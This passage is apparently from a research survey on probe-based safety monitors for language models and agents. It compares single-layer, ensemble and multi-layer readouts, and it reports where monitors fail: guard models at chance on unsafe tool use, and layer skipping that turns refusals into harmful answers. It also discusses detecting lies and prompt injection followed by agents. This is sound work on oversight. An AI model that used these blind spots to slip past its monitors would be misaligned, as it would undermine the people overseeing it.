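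As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data that did not differ in honesty. Probes separated these copies almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards, so fine-tuning itself leaves a detectable trace that gives probes a second shortcut. The trace's direction had little in common with the honesty direction, but some of the honesty probes' confidence may still have come from it. Early separability was also fragile in Llama-3.1-8B, where adding random noise to the dishonest copy's activations cut AUROC to 0.61 in the early layers but left it above 0.99 in the middle and late layers.

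Words outside the tokens a probe reads can also affect its score. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, the probe reads identical tokens in both versions, so the vocabulary of those tokens can't distinguish them. But the instruction before them contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and attention can copy information about that word into later tokens. A perfect score at layer 12 may mean only that this copying has finished. Their best probe kept an AUROC of 0.992 on a test set where the instructions again marked the deception, but the highest score was 0.706 on a test set where the answers themselves were true or false.

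Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text helps show whether the probe has learned more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made this comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B got 94% fully right and a classifier that only counts words got 83%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the word-count classifier to 39%. The probe had evidently learned more than vocabulary, but its 34-point drop suggests that it also relied partly on wording. Nguyen and colleagues' main probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for special-character count. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, probes did 15 points better than a text classifier for Llama-8B but 9 points worse for Falcon-H1R.

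These checks usually compare one finished probe with one text classifier. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing could make that comparison at every depth, which would be more useful to a developer choosing a layer.

### Matched pairs of agent trajectories

Jiao and Anderson took more care than most to exclude such shortcuts. They were interested in guard models, which mostly learned to judge single messages. But an AI agent can do harm without writing anything harmful, for instance by correctly paying an invoice when the user had only authorised a review. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which appears directly in a request or an action.

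To isolate unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs of trajectories from TraceSafe, a benchmark of recorded agent runs with messages, tool calls and results. The two trajectories in a pair have identical messages and final actions, and differ only in the schema of the called tool, which describes the tool's inputs. In half the unsafe trajectories, the schema lacks type hints and default values. In the other half, it lacks units and formats, or has abbreviated input names and no descriptions. In one pair, the agent sends a user's name and password to a Twitter login tool. The safe schema labels the two inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe one labels them only "u" and "p", so nothing in it shows which input is for the password.

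For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson used 258 pairs from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated agent sessions. The two sessions in each pair share a scenario and a set of tools, but the agent behaves harmfully in one and safely in the other. In one pair, the user asks how to modify a drone for aggressive use, and one agent explains how to arm it while the other declines. The wording can't be identical here, so they chose pairs that overlapped as much as possible. The median length ratio between the two sessions in a pair was 1.01.

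They tested three open guard models, Qwen3Guard-4B, LlamaGuard3-8B and AgentDoG-4B, the last of which specialises in agents. A guard's output score was its raw score for the label "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe". They measured rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member has the higher score, with ties counting half. As with AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. To read the inside of a model, they computed a direction at each layer l from the activations at the last token:

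v_l = sum over pairs of [h_l(unsafe) − h_l(safe)], scaled to length 1

and scored each trajectory by v_l·h_l. They always left out the pairs under test when computing the direction.

The guards' outputs had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on harmful content, but all three guards were at chance or below on unsafe tool use. A direction inside the same guards ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and a direction inside the general-purpose models that developers had built the guards from ranked up to 98% correctly. The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and declined towards the last layer, which a guard's label comes from.

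To test whether the direction only detected a damaged schema, Jiao and Anderson made placebo trajectories with the same damage to a tool that the agent never calls. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked unsafe trajectories above safe ones in 98.1% of pairs, but placebos above safe ones in only 54.4%. It ranked unsafe trajectories above placebos in 95.6%. So the activations reflect a relation between the action and the tool's description that a word count could not easily capture.

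The comparison with the guards' outputs isn't quite even, however, because the direction was derived from labelled pairs with the same two kinds of damage, while the outputs were not adapted to them. A rank accuracy of 0.94 shows that the difference is linearly readable, but not that the guards represent it as dangerous. The labels follow TraceSafe's definition of a hazard, and nobody reran the agents to see whether a vaguer schema led to mistakes. Using model internals also helped much less with harmful content, where the best direction in Qwen3-4B had a rank accuracy of 0.733.

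Jiao and Anderson next asked whether the two kinds of risk share a direction. In both general-purpose models, the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed near zero through most layers. When they split the pairs for one risk in half and computed a direction from each half, the similarity between those two directions reached 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noise doesn't explain the low similarity between risks. A direction for one risk also ranked pairs for the other less accurately.

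They repeated this last test within a single benchmark, after removing the direction that separates all unsafe runs from safe ones. Readouts for each risk then had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. Scores below 0.5 on the other risk are expected if the removed direction is the overall difference of means. Let d_1 and d_2 be the differences between the average activations of each risk group and those of the safe runs, and let n_1 and n_2 be the sizes of the groups. The removed direction is then proportional to n_1·d_1 + n_2·d_2, so what remains of d_1 and d_2 after the removal must point in opposite directions.

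The near-right angle means that a probe trained only on harmful content may miss unsafe tool use, but one layer can still hold information about both. Jiao and Anderson broke down the score of one linear probe at layer 22 of Qwen3-4B and found that 23 of the 2,560 dimensions accounted for half of the gap between safe and unsafe tool use, and 16 accounted for half of the gap in harmful content. The 23 dimensions contributed 11% of the content gap, and the 16 contributed 1% of the tool-use gap.

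### What the model acts on

The guards in this experiment had information in their activations that did not affect their answers. The same can happen in the models that a monitor watches. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the features that a probe reads overlap with those that drive a model's answer. They used Long and colleagues' true-or-false task on Gemma-2-9B, with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features at layer 20, and ranked the features in two ways:

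1. by |w·d_i|, where w is the probe's direction and d_i the direction that feature i adds to the activations
2. by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to a small change in the feature

The two rankings had 12 of their top 100 features in common. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the activations and letting the model continue. Ablating 16 shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it on 27%. Ablating equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and ablating random sets changed it on 1%. But ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as ablating the shared ones.

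The gap was narrower on statements not used for the rankings, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The first ranking also leaves out how active a feature is, so a feature that rarely fires can rank first. When activity was included, 16 features chosen using the probe changed 17.6% of answers. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what a model uses, but the probe and the model do use some of the same information.

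Li and Harris separated recognition from action in a different way, by switching layers on and off in models that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the ordinary Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 8% of the time, while FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of it, did so 42% of the time. Running all the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt lowered FlexiDepth's rate to 9.6%, but running them only while it wrote the answer lowered it to just 36.4%. Most of the increase in harmful answers therefore came from skipping layers during prompt processing.

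Harmful intent was readable by layer 16, where Li and Harris's probe had an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored as dangerous at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. A single later layer could decide whether the model refused. When one prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the layer-16 probe gave it a high danger score, and the model refused but wrote the report if layer 21 was skipped. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases and left 170 refusals unchanged. Since these models already skip layers, the gap between recognition and refusal may be wider in them than in models that run every layer.

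The state at layer 16 has some influence on refusal. Li and Harris took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing login vulnerabilities and replaced the activations of its last token at layer 16 with those from a request about exploiting such vulnerabilities. The model then began by declining to provide tutorials, but went on to explain the repairs. A random replacement of the same size did not have this effect. This single example suggests that later layers use the danger signal but sometimes give it too little weight.

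The layers that most influence a behaviour may not be the layers where a probe detects it best. Bajwa and Poesio added their directions to the activations of five neighbouring layers at a time and asked the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. For sycophancy and high stakes, the effect was largest at layers 6 to 10, at least nine layers before the layer where a probe worked best. The effect was mostly on the model's judgement of transcripts, and its own answers hardly changed in most tests.

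A model's statements about itself can't replace a probe either. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's score with how much awareness of a test each model's text showed. At least 93.9% of the responses showed none, and the rank correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 at every layer of all six models.

### Whether several layers could catch the gap

For many monitors, the gap between recognition and action is harmless or even useful. Li and Harris's layer-16 probe would flag the request for a fake news report whether or not layer 21 ran, and a monitor that must also detect whether the model complied can read the model's answer.

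Suppose, though, that a developer wants to predict compliance before the model writes anything. The monitor should then respond to requests that look harmful in the activations and that the model is not about to refuse. Let w_r be a direction for harm and w_q a direction for refusal. If both are readable at layer l, the score

w_r·h_l − w_q·h_l = (w_r − w_q)·h_l

is an ordinary single-layer probe. A second layer becomes necessary only if the sign of harm fades before the decision to refuse takes shape. The evidence so far suggests that it mostly persists. Li and Harris still found the danger signal at layer 20, close to the layers that decided the outcome, and Jiao and Anderson's profile lost only two points by the last layer. Even if harm and refusal were readable at different layers, "harmful and not refused" is a label of the "both bits" kind, which separately trained probes can handle.

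Lies are harder to detect. A model lies about a factual statement when its answer differs from what its activations indicate to be true. If truth and answer are each coded as a bit, a lie means that exactly one of the two bits is 1. No linear readout of the two bits can detect this when true and false statements and honest and dishonest answers are all equally common. Long and colleagues believe that the middle layers hold the facts and that later layers reverse the answer, though they note that their probes can't prove it. If so, a nonlinear classifier with access to both depths could detect the mismatch. Reading both depths would be unnecessary if one layer held both bits, or if the network computed a separate feature for deception. The differences that Long and colleagues found between honest and dishonest instructions suggest that it might compute such a feature.

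How activations change across layers could also help detect disguised requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how far activations lie along a harm direction at each layer. The average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 for harmful prompts and stayed near zero for harmless ones. The paper argues that the shape of this rise identifies a jailbreak better than its endpoint, because a disguised request looks harmless until the network has processed its meaning. A harmless prompt with alarming words might instead score high from the start, in which case subtracting an early score from a late one would distinguish the two. Testing this would require pairs of prompts with the same late score and different early ones, since averages can't establish it.

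A training-data filter by Li, Song and colleagues provides some practical evidence. They scaled each layer's computation up and down and measured the difference in the number of safe responses to harmful queries. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 mattered in many languages, layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. They then scored fine-tuning examples at the shared layer and at the layers specific to each language, and discarded the most dangerous examples. Compared with a filter that used one layer, this reduced harmful responses after fine-tuning in three of four models and made no real difference in the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The gain may come as much from choosing layers to suit the language as from using several layers.

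Li and Harris used 200 prompts to fit a separate probe at each layer, predicting whether a prompt was harmful. A more direct test would be to relabel the same prompts by whether the model complied, then compare the best single layer with a classifier that uses layers 16 to 24 together.

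## Training one classifier on all layers at once

A joint readout is one classifier trained on several layers of a frozen network, and its main difficulty is the size of its input. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers that each produce 2,560 numbers per token, or 92,160 in total, but a safety data set may have only a few hundred labelled examples. The main designs differ in how they shrink the input before classifying it.

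### Concatenation

The simplest design doesn't shrink it at all. It joins the layers end to end and fits an ordinary linear probe to the result:

h = [h_1; h_2; …; h_L]

For a model with L layers and d numbers per layer, the probe has L·d + 1 parameters and needs about 2·L·d operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each input. Cunningham and colleagues give a figure of 377,000 operations for a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, which is negligible compared with the computation a separate classifier needs.

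A probe trained on all layers at once can in principle subtract one layer from another, but the usual penalty on squared weights discourages this. Suppose k layers all contain the same feature and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on it. Putting all the weight on one layer adds 1 to the sum of squares, while spreading it evenly adds only k·(1/k)² = 1/k, so the penalty favours averaging. Subtraction can require much larger weights. If two layers differ only by 0.1·s, where s is the signal, the probe needs weights of 10 and −10 to recover s, which adds 200 to the sum. With few examples and a strong penalty, the probe may do little more than average the layers.

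### Selected neurons

SIREN, the detector of harmful text from *LLM Safety From Within*, first picks out the numbers in each layer that look useful, which its developers call safety neurons. It works in five steps:

1. Average each layer's activations over the tokens of the text to get one vector x_l per layer.
2. Fit a linear probe to each x_l with the penalty λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + …), which drives the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero.
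3. Rank the neurons in the layer by the size of their weights, and keep the smallest set S_l that holds a chosen share η of the total weight.
4. Score each layer by the F1 of its probe on validation data, f_l, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1: α_l = (f_l − f_min)/(f_max − f_min).
5. Join the selected neurons, z = [α_1·x_1[S_1]; …; α_L·x_L[S_L]], and train a small neural network to classify z.

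The layer with the worst probe gets α_l = 0, which removes it. For the other layers, α_l only rescales the inputs to the final network, which could undo the rescaling by changing its own weights. The weighting therefore biases training towards the better layers but doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on them. It raised average F1 by 1.3 percentage points over treating all layers alike, on both small models in the test. Nearly half of the gain came from one of the seven benchmarks.

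The classifier needs few neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting η to 0.6 keeps 571 of 32,706 neurons and gives an average F1 of 84.0%, while setting it to 0.9 keeps 4,214 and gives 85.8%.

As described earlier, step 3 may discard a neuron that would help only in combination with another layer. Jiao and Anderson used the same kind of selection in TACIT, their monitor for AI agents. A version that kept every dimension scored 0.7 points lower than the best selection on Qwen3-4B and 0.9 points lower on Llama-3.1-8B. Either the discarded neurons had little to add, or the extra weights caused enough overfitting to cancel their benefit. Keeping only about 2% of the dimensions lowered the score by 1.3 to 1.4 points.

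### Attention across layers

Once training ends, the two designs above read the same neurons in every text. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, proposed a classifier, CLAP, that can shift its attention between layers from one text to the next. It detects hallucinations, fluent but false statements by a language model. CLAP takes the activations at the last token of an answer and treats the layers as if they were the words of a sentence. It first projects each layer to 128 numbers, u_l = P·h_l, with the same matrix P for every layer. A small transformer of one or two layers then combines them. Stripped to its core, the attention step computes a weight for each layer and a weighted sum:

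a_l = exp(q·K·u_l) / [exp(q·K·u_1) + … + exp(q·K·u_L)]

output = a_1·V·u_1 + … + a_L·V·u_L

The vector q and the matrices P, K and V are learned during training, and a linear classifier turns the output into a probability. Since a_l depends on u_l, CLAP can give the most weight to layer 12 for one answer and to layer 25 for another. The weighted average that Tenney and colleagues used to study BERT had the same layer weights for every sentence.

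Another detector, ACT-ViT, applies attention to tokens as well as layers. According to *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026), it arranges a response's activations in a grid of layers by tokens, shrinks the grid to a fixed size and classifies it with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images. Each language model needs its own linear adapter, but several models can share the vision transformer.

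Sharma and colleagues' own detector, LOTUS, compresses the activations without using labels. For every layer and dimension it summarises the response's tokens in three ways: the maximum, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. Each summary is a matrix X with a row for each layer, which LOTUS reduces from both sides:

G = U_Lᵀ·X·U_F

LOTUS uses only layers 15 to 23. U_L combines these nine layers into four or five mixtures, and U_F combines thousands of dimensions into 64 mixtures. LOTUS chooses U_L and U_F to keep as much of the variation in X as possible. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, then makes the decision from the 896 numbers in the three reduced matrices.

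LOTUS uses separate mixtures for layers and dimensions, which need far fewer coefficients than a general projection of the same output size (1.15 million against 45.6 million for Qwen2.5-7B). With all the training questions, the two kinds of projection had AUROCs within 0.008 of each other. When Sharma and colleagues cut the training set to between 5% and 50% of its full size, LOTUS's projection scored up to 0.05 higher in some settings, but results in others were mixed. A joint readout that makes the layers share coefficients may therefore work better when labels are scarce. However, it can lose a signal in a direction with little variation before the signal reaches the classifier.

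### Size and running cost

| Design | Model it reads | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One probe in TACIT | Qwen3-4B | 5,121 |
| Ensemble of probes in TACIT | Qwen3-4B | about 56,000 |
| Linear probe on all layers | Qwen3-4B | 92,161 |
| CLAP | Llama-7B | 0.9 to 1.1 million |
| Projections in LOTUS | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.15 million, set without labels |
| One multi-layer classifier in TACIT | Qwen3-4B | about 3 million |
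| SIREN | Qwen3-4B | 14 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | about 4 billion |

(The TACIT probe has twice as many weights as a layer has dimensions because it reads both the last token and the average over tokens.)

The compute a classifier needs at run time depends mainly on which model's activations it reads. Unlike a probe on the deployed model, TACIT needs a full pass through a separate model, because it runs its own frozen copy of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B over the record of what another agent did. But it doesn't have to generate an answer. On Qwen3-4B it took 40 milliseconds per agent run, compared with 53 for the guard model AgentDoG-4B, which generates a two-token label, and 215 for Qwen3Guard-4B, which generates about 13 tokens.

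A monitor that runs its own copy of a model can also stop the forward pass early if it doesn't use the late layers. Jiao and Anderson cut their multi-layer classifier off at layer 22 of 36, and its macro-F1 fell only from 86.2% to 85.3%. They expect this to save about 39% of the computation.

Storage during training can be a bigger obstacle than computation. For 99,600 answers to trivia questions, ACT-ViT stored 106 to 122 gigabytes of activations, while LOTUS stored about 30.

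### Gains over a single layer

The strongest evidence for training one probe on all layers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to bypass the model's safeguards. With each probe's threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

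The probe scores an answer while the model is writing it. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position in proportion to exp(average score). Without the weighting, the loss would penalise the probe for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. Removing either the averaging or the weighting let more attacks through. The layer test kept this method and varied only the number of layers, which makes it cleaner than most comparisons of this kind. It also measured misses at a low false-alarm rate, which a monitor needs. The probe had enough training data, since using more than a quarter of what was available brought no improvement.

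The comparison depends on which layers the smaller probes read, because a poor choice would make adding the other layers look more useful than it is. The comparison also omits separately trained probes whose scores are averaged, so the improvement might not require joint training. The 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to ordinary conversation. On harmless scientific requests, the all-layer probe raised more false alarms than Anthropic's separate classifiers.

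SIREN's advantage looks larger but is harder to interpret. On Qwen3-4B its average F1 was 86.7%, about 8 points above the best single-layer probe and 3.3 points above a guard model built from the same base. But SIREN also replaced the linear classifier with a neural network. Its developers varied the selection threshold, the layer weights and the strength of the penalty, but these tests don't show how much of the gain came from the extra layers and how much from the stronger classifier. A neural network of similar size trained on one good layer would have been the natural control. The single-layer probes were also used to choose neurons, and a developer who wanted only the best single-layer detector might have fitted them differently.

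The gains are smaller for hallucinations. Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five language models, using two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning problems. Its average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.016 higher than that of the better of two last-layer probes, one linear and one nonlinear. But the last layer is a weak baseline, since probes on middle layers usually do better. On Gemma-2B, a linear probe on one well-chosen attention head beat CLAP, 0.735 to 0.727.

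The paper's own ablation also suggests that attention isn't what matters. It replaces attention with concatenation after the shared projection, followed by a linear classifier. If nothing nonlinear comes between those steps, this is a linear probe on all layers. The projection doesn't restrict the probe, because 32 layers need at most 32 different weight vectors, and 128 dimensions are enough to represent all of them.

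| Classifier on Llama-7B | Trivia questions | Search-engine questions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over layers, linear | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers per layer | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| Concatenation, 4,096 numbers per layer | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| CLAP, two attention layers | 0.820 | 0.866 |

The scores are AUROCs. Concatenation beat attention on both sets of questions, even with half as many parameters. Taking the maximum over layers did much worse, probably because it discards which layer each value came from.

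The LOTUS results also suggest a modest benefit. On reading-comprehension questions with Qwen2.5-7B, classifiers on single layers between 15 and 23 had an average AUROC of 0.868, while LOTUS scored 0.883 using only the maxima from all nine layers. The best single layer is at least as good as the average, so this version of LOTUS beat it by at most about 0.015. LOTUS outscored HARP, a detector that reads only the final layer, by 0.07 on average, but the two also summarise tokens differently and use different classifiers.

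LOTUS explicitly includes the changes between consecutive layers, which allows a rough test of whether they add useful information. They added little, since a version using only the percentiles of the activations themselves scored on average within about 0.001 of the full version. This doesn't rule out a useful signal in the changes, because a classifier with percentiles from nine layers can already compare layers indirectly.

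### Joint training or just an ensemble?

Jiao and Anderson came closest to separating the value of joint training from that of combining several classifiers. They trained TACIT on about 7,600 agent runs from six benchmarks and tested it on 1,900 others. It comes in three versions:

- The probe reads one layer, 22 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
- The ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained probes.
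- The multi-layer version selects neurons from many layers, much as SIREN does, and classifies them jointly.

The table gives average macro-F1 in per cent. For the unseen benchmarks, Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it. They also fully fine-tuned both models on the same training data and then fitted the three versions to the fine-tuned models.

| Classifier | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, unseen benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, unseen benchmarks |
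|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80.7 | 62.6 | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.4 | 63.3 | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| Multi-layer | 86.2 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned model's own answer | 84.2 | – | 85.8 | – |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model | 84.3 | – | 85.4 | – |
| Ensemble on the fine-tuned model | 86.4 | – | 86.4 | – |
| Multi-layer on the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | – | 87.0 | – |

On Qwen3-4B, the multi-layer probe scored 5.5 points higher than a single probe, but the ensemble also scored 4.7 points higher. How much we can conclude from this about reading layers jointly depends on how Jiao and Anderson built the ensemble. They started with a pool of candidate probes that differed in layer, token-combining method and penalty strength. They then added whichever candidate most improved the average score on validation data, allowed the same probe to be added more than once, and stopped after at most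 20 additions. The ensemble could therefore include probes from different layers, but Jiao and Anderson don't list which layers the chosen probes came from.

If the members span several layers, the remaining 0.8 points are roughly what joint training adds to averaging. If they all come from around layer 22, the 0.8 points also include whatever the other layers contribute. Either way, this gain is well within the 95% margin of about 1.7 points on the multi-layer score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gain was only 0.3 points.

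The multi-layer score also comes from an ensemble. Jiao and Anderson trained many cross-layer classifiers, some linear and some small neural networks, and combined them by the same selection procedure. The scores of 85.4 and 86.2 are for averages of single-layer probes and joint readouts, respectively, so comparing them doesn't show what one joint readout would score. The single probe was also at a disadvantage unrelated to layers, because its threshold stayed at 0.5 while the other two versions could tune theirs on validation data. Tuning the threshold can raise macro-F1 even if the ranking of cases stays the same.

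The multi-layer version's average gain is small, but the differences on individual benchmarks are larger. On AgentDojo, where an agent counts as unsafe if it follows instructions planted in the data its tools return, the multi-layer version scored 76.9% and the ensemble 71.0% (Qwen3-4B). On TraceSafe, the benchmark with the altered tool descriptions, the multi-layer version scored 86.5% and the ensemble 88.7%. Without AgentDojo, the multi-layer version would have had no average lead on Qwen3-4B. Jiao and Anderson's margins of error on AgentDojo are above five points, but the multi-layer version also led on that benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, 72.2% to 68.8%. Combining layers could plausibly help on AgentDojo because whether an agent obeyed a planted instruction depends on both where the instruction came from and what the agent did.

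Full fine-tuning, which changed all of the model's weights, did no better overall than the frozen multi-layer version. It trailed by 2.0 points on Qwen3-4B and led by 0.4 on Llama-3.1-8B. It beat the single frozen probe by 3.5 and 4.2 points respectively. The comparison slightly favours TACIT, because the multi-layer version combined several classifiers while the fine-tuned model relied only on its own answer. When Jiao and Anderson fitted all three versions to the fine-tuned models, the single probe gained almost nothing over the model's own answer, the ensemble gained 2.2 and 0.6 points, and joint reading added another 0.1 and 0.6.

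Fine-tuning also moved the best layer for a single probe from 22 to 33 in Qwen3-4B and from 16 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits Alain and Bengio's observation that classes become most separable near the output when the network has learned to predict those classes.

### Six hundred training examples

The clearest evidence against joint reading comes from *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Bakker and Louizos. They had six language models respond to prompts from two safety data sets and used a guard model to label the responses as safe or unsafe. They then trained probes, on 600 examples each, to predict the labels from the activations. As mentioned earlier, reading all layers made little difference to linear probes and hurt small neural networks. The table gives the AUROCs.

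| Data set | Linear, one layer | Linear, all layers | Neural network, one layer | Neural network, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.892 | 0.835 | 0.729 |

The neural networks did worse than linear probes even on one layer, so their further drop on all layers is mostly due to using a classifier poorly suited to so little data. With 64 hidden units and all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B as input, the network has about 8.4 million weights to fit to 600 examples. Stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap. The result is a reason for caution about designs like SIREN's when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that the other layers contain no additional useful information.

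A second experiment shows the same dependence on regularisation more directly. Bakker and Louizos trained linear probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions before the model answered. Averaged over six sets of questions, the all-layer probe scored about 0.003 below the single-layer probe when both had the same penalty, and about 0.003 above it when the all-layer probe's penalty was a hundred times stronger. They don't report the single-layer probe with the stronger penalty, so the gain may come entirely from the penalty rather than the extra layers. They chose the single layer, at 80% of each model's depth, based on layer sweeps scored on test data, which may slightly inflate its score.

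These results may be compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic had plenty of examples for fitting the extra weights, while Bakker and Louizos had only 600. The measures also differ, and classifiers with similar AUROC can perform differently at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Bakker and Louizos could hardly have measured performance at that rate with a test set of 200. Varying the number of examples and the number of layers together would show when a joint readout starts to help, but neither experiment did this.

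### New data and updated models

Reading more layers might also make a monitor less dependent on the quirks of its training data, and Jiao and Anderson's results on unseen benchmarks give this some support. The multi-layer version beat the ensemble by 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, larger leads than on benchmarks used in training. But most of the Qwen3-4B lead came from one benchmark, ASSEBench, where the multi-layer version scored 84.3% and the ensemble scored 72.9%. All three versions also scored at least 17 points lower on benchmarks left out of training, so adding layers improved the score far less than training on examples from the same benchmark.

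Suresh and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on one kind of question and tested them on another, in twenty combinations. CLAP's AUROC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher than that of a probe on the training domain's best layer in four language models, and 1.6% lower in the fifth. CLAP also beat a majority vote of separately trained probes in all five models. But CLAP is nonlinear and the probes were linear, so again the layers weren't the only difference. CLAP was roughly level with plain concatenation on one transfer test and ahead by about 0.02 on another. Both methods scored below 0.6 on these tests, too close to guessing to be useful as monitors.

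Joint reading had its most striking effect when the language model itself changed after training. Bakker and Louizos use a representation that replaces activations with angles. They pick a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe a new text by the angle between its activations and those of each anchor:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a_1)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))]

Here h can be one layer or several joined together, and the probe has one weight per anchor in both cases. Adding layers therefore doesn't add weights, which removes the usual disadvantage of a joint readout. Using all layers made little difference on ordinary tests. In predicting whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, anchored probes had an AUROC of 0.818 with all layers and 0.816 with one. An ordinary single-layer probe scored 0.779, so almost all of the improvement came from the anchors.

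The results were different after the models were updated. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in two Qwen2.5 models, froze the probes, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. In the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary single-layer probes lost between 0.048 and 0.081 in AUROC, and single-layer probes with anchors lost between 0.065 and 0.130. A probe with anchors that read six layers joined together lost at most 0.012. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the six-layer probe lost 0.033 to 0.042, and the single-layer probes with anchors lost 0.040 to 0.074.

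Since both kinds of anchored probe use the same method, the difference between them comes from the layers. The size of that difference is less certain, because the single-layer figures are averages over all six layers, including some that a developer would not have chosen. Bakker and Louizos didn't test an ordinary linear probe on the same six layers, so it is unclear whether one would be just as stable or would need the anchors.

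## Averaging probes trained separately on each layer

In this method, each probe is trained separately on its own layer, and the monitor averages their scores. In TACIT, a monitor for AI agents, an ensemble of this kind accounted for most of the improvement over a single probe on Qwen3-4B. Adding a layer doesn't add weights to the existing probes, so overfitting is less likely than with one probe trained jointly on several layers.

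### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues built LayerMix to detect hallucinations. It works in five steps:

1. Run the labelled texts through the frozen model and store the activations at the last token of every layer.
2. Fit a linear probe at each layer, with a strong penalty on squared weights, and measure its AUROC by five-fold cross-validation on the training examples.
3. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
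4. Retrain a probe on each of the five, using all the training examples.
5. For a new text, average the five probabilities with equal weights.

With 5,000 examples, scoring every layer takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and the final training takes another five.

Lee and colleagues tested LayerMix on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions, and HaluEval and FaithDial, which have dialogues with factual and made-up replies. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models, including results for CLAP, the classifier with attention across layers, which they trained on the same activations.

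| Classifier | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Best layer in hindsight | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Five best layers, averaged (LayerMix) | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

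LayerMix beat the best single layer by only 0.002, and the difference was statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and data set. In a larger test on 25 models with up to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the best layer in 72 of 75 cases, and its lead was always less than 0.01.

Lee and colleagues think the main benefit of LayerMix is that it does as well as the best layer without anyone having to know in advance which layer that is. The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama, between 14 and 16 in Mistral and always 18 in Qwen, so no fixed rule suits all three. LayerMix raised 15% to 20% fewer false alarms than a probe on the middle layer when both caught 90% of hallucinations. But this benefit may come from cross-validation rather than averaging. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of layers, they reported a score of 0.952 for one, three and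 ten layers, the same as for the best layer in hindsight. A developer who used the layer with the best cross-validation score would probably have lost very little.

The comparison with CLAP slightly favours LayerMix, because CLAP trained on two thirds of the examples and LayerMix on four fifths. CLAP trailed by 0.046 on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), 0.022 on FaithDial (5,848) and 0.009 on HaluEval (20,000). CLAP's classifier has around a million weights and may need more data than the smaller datasets provide.

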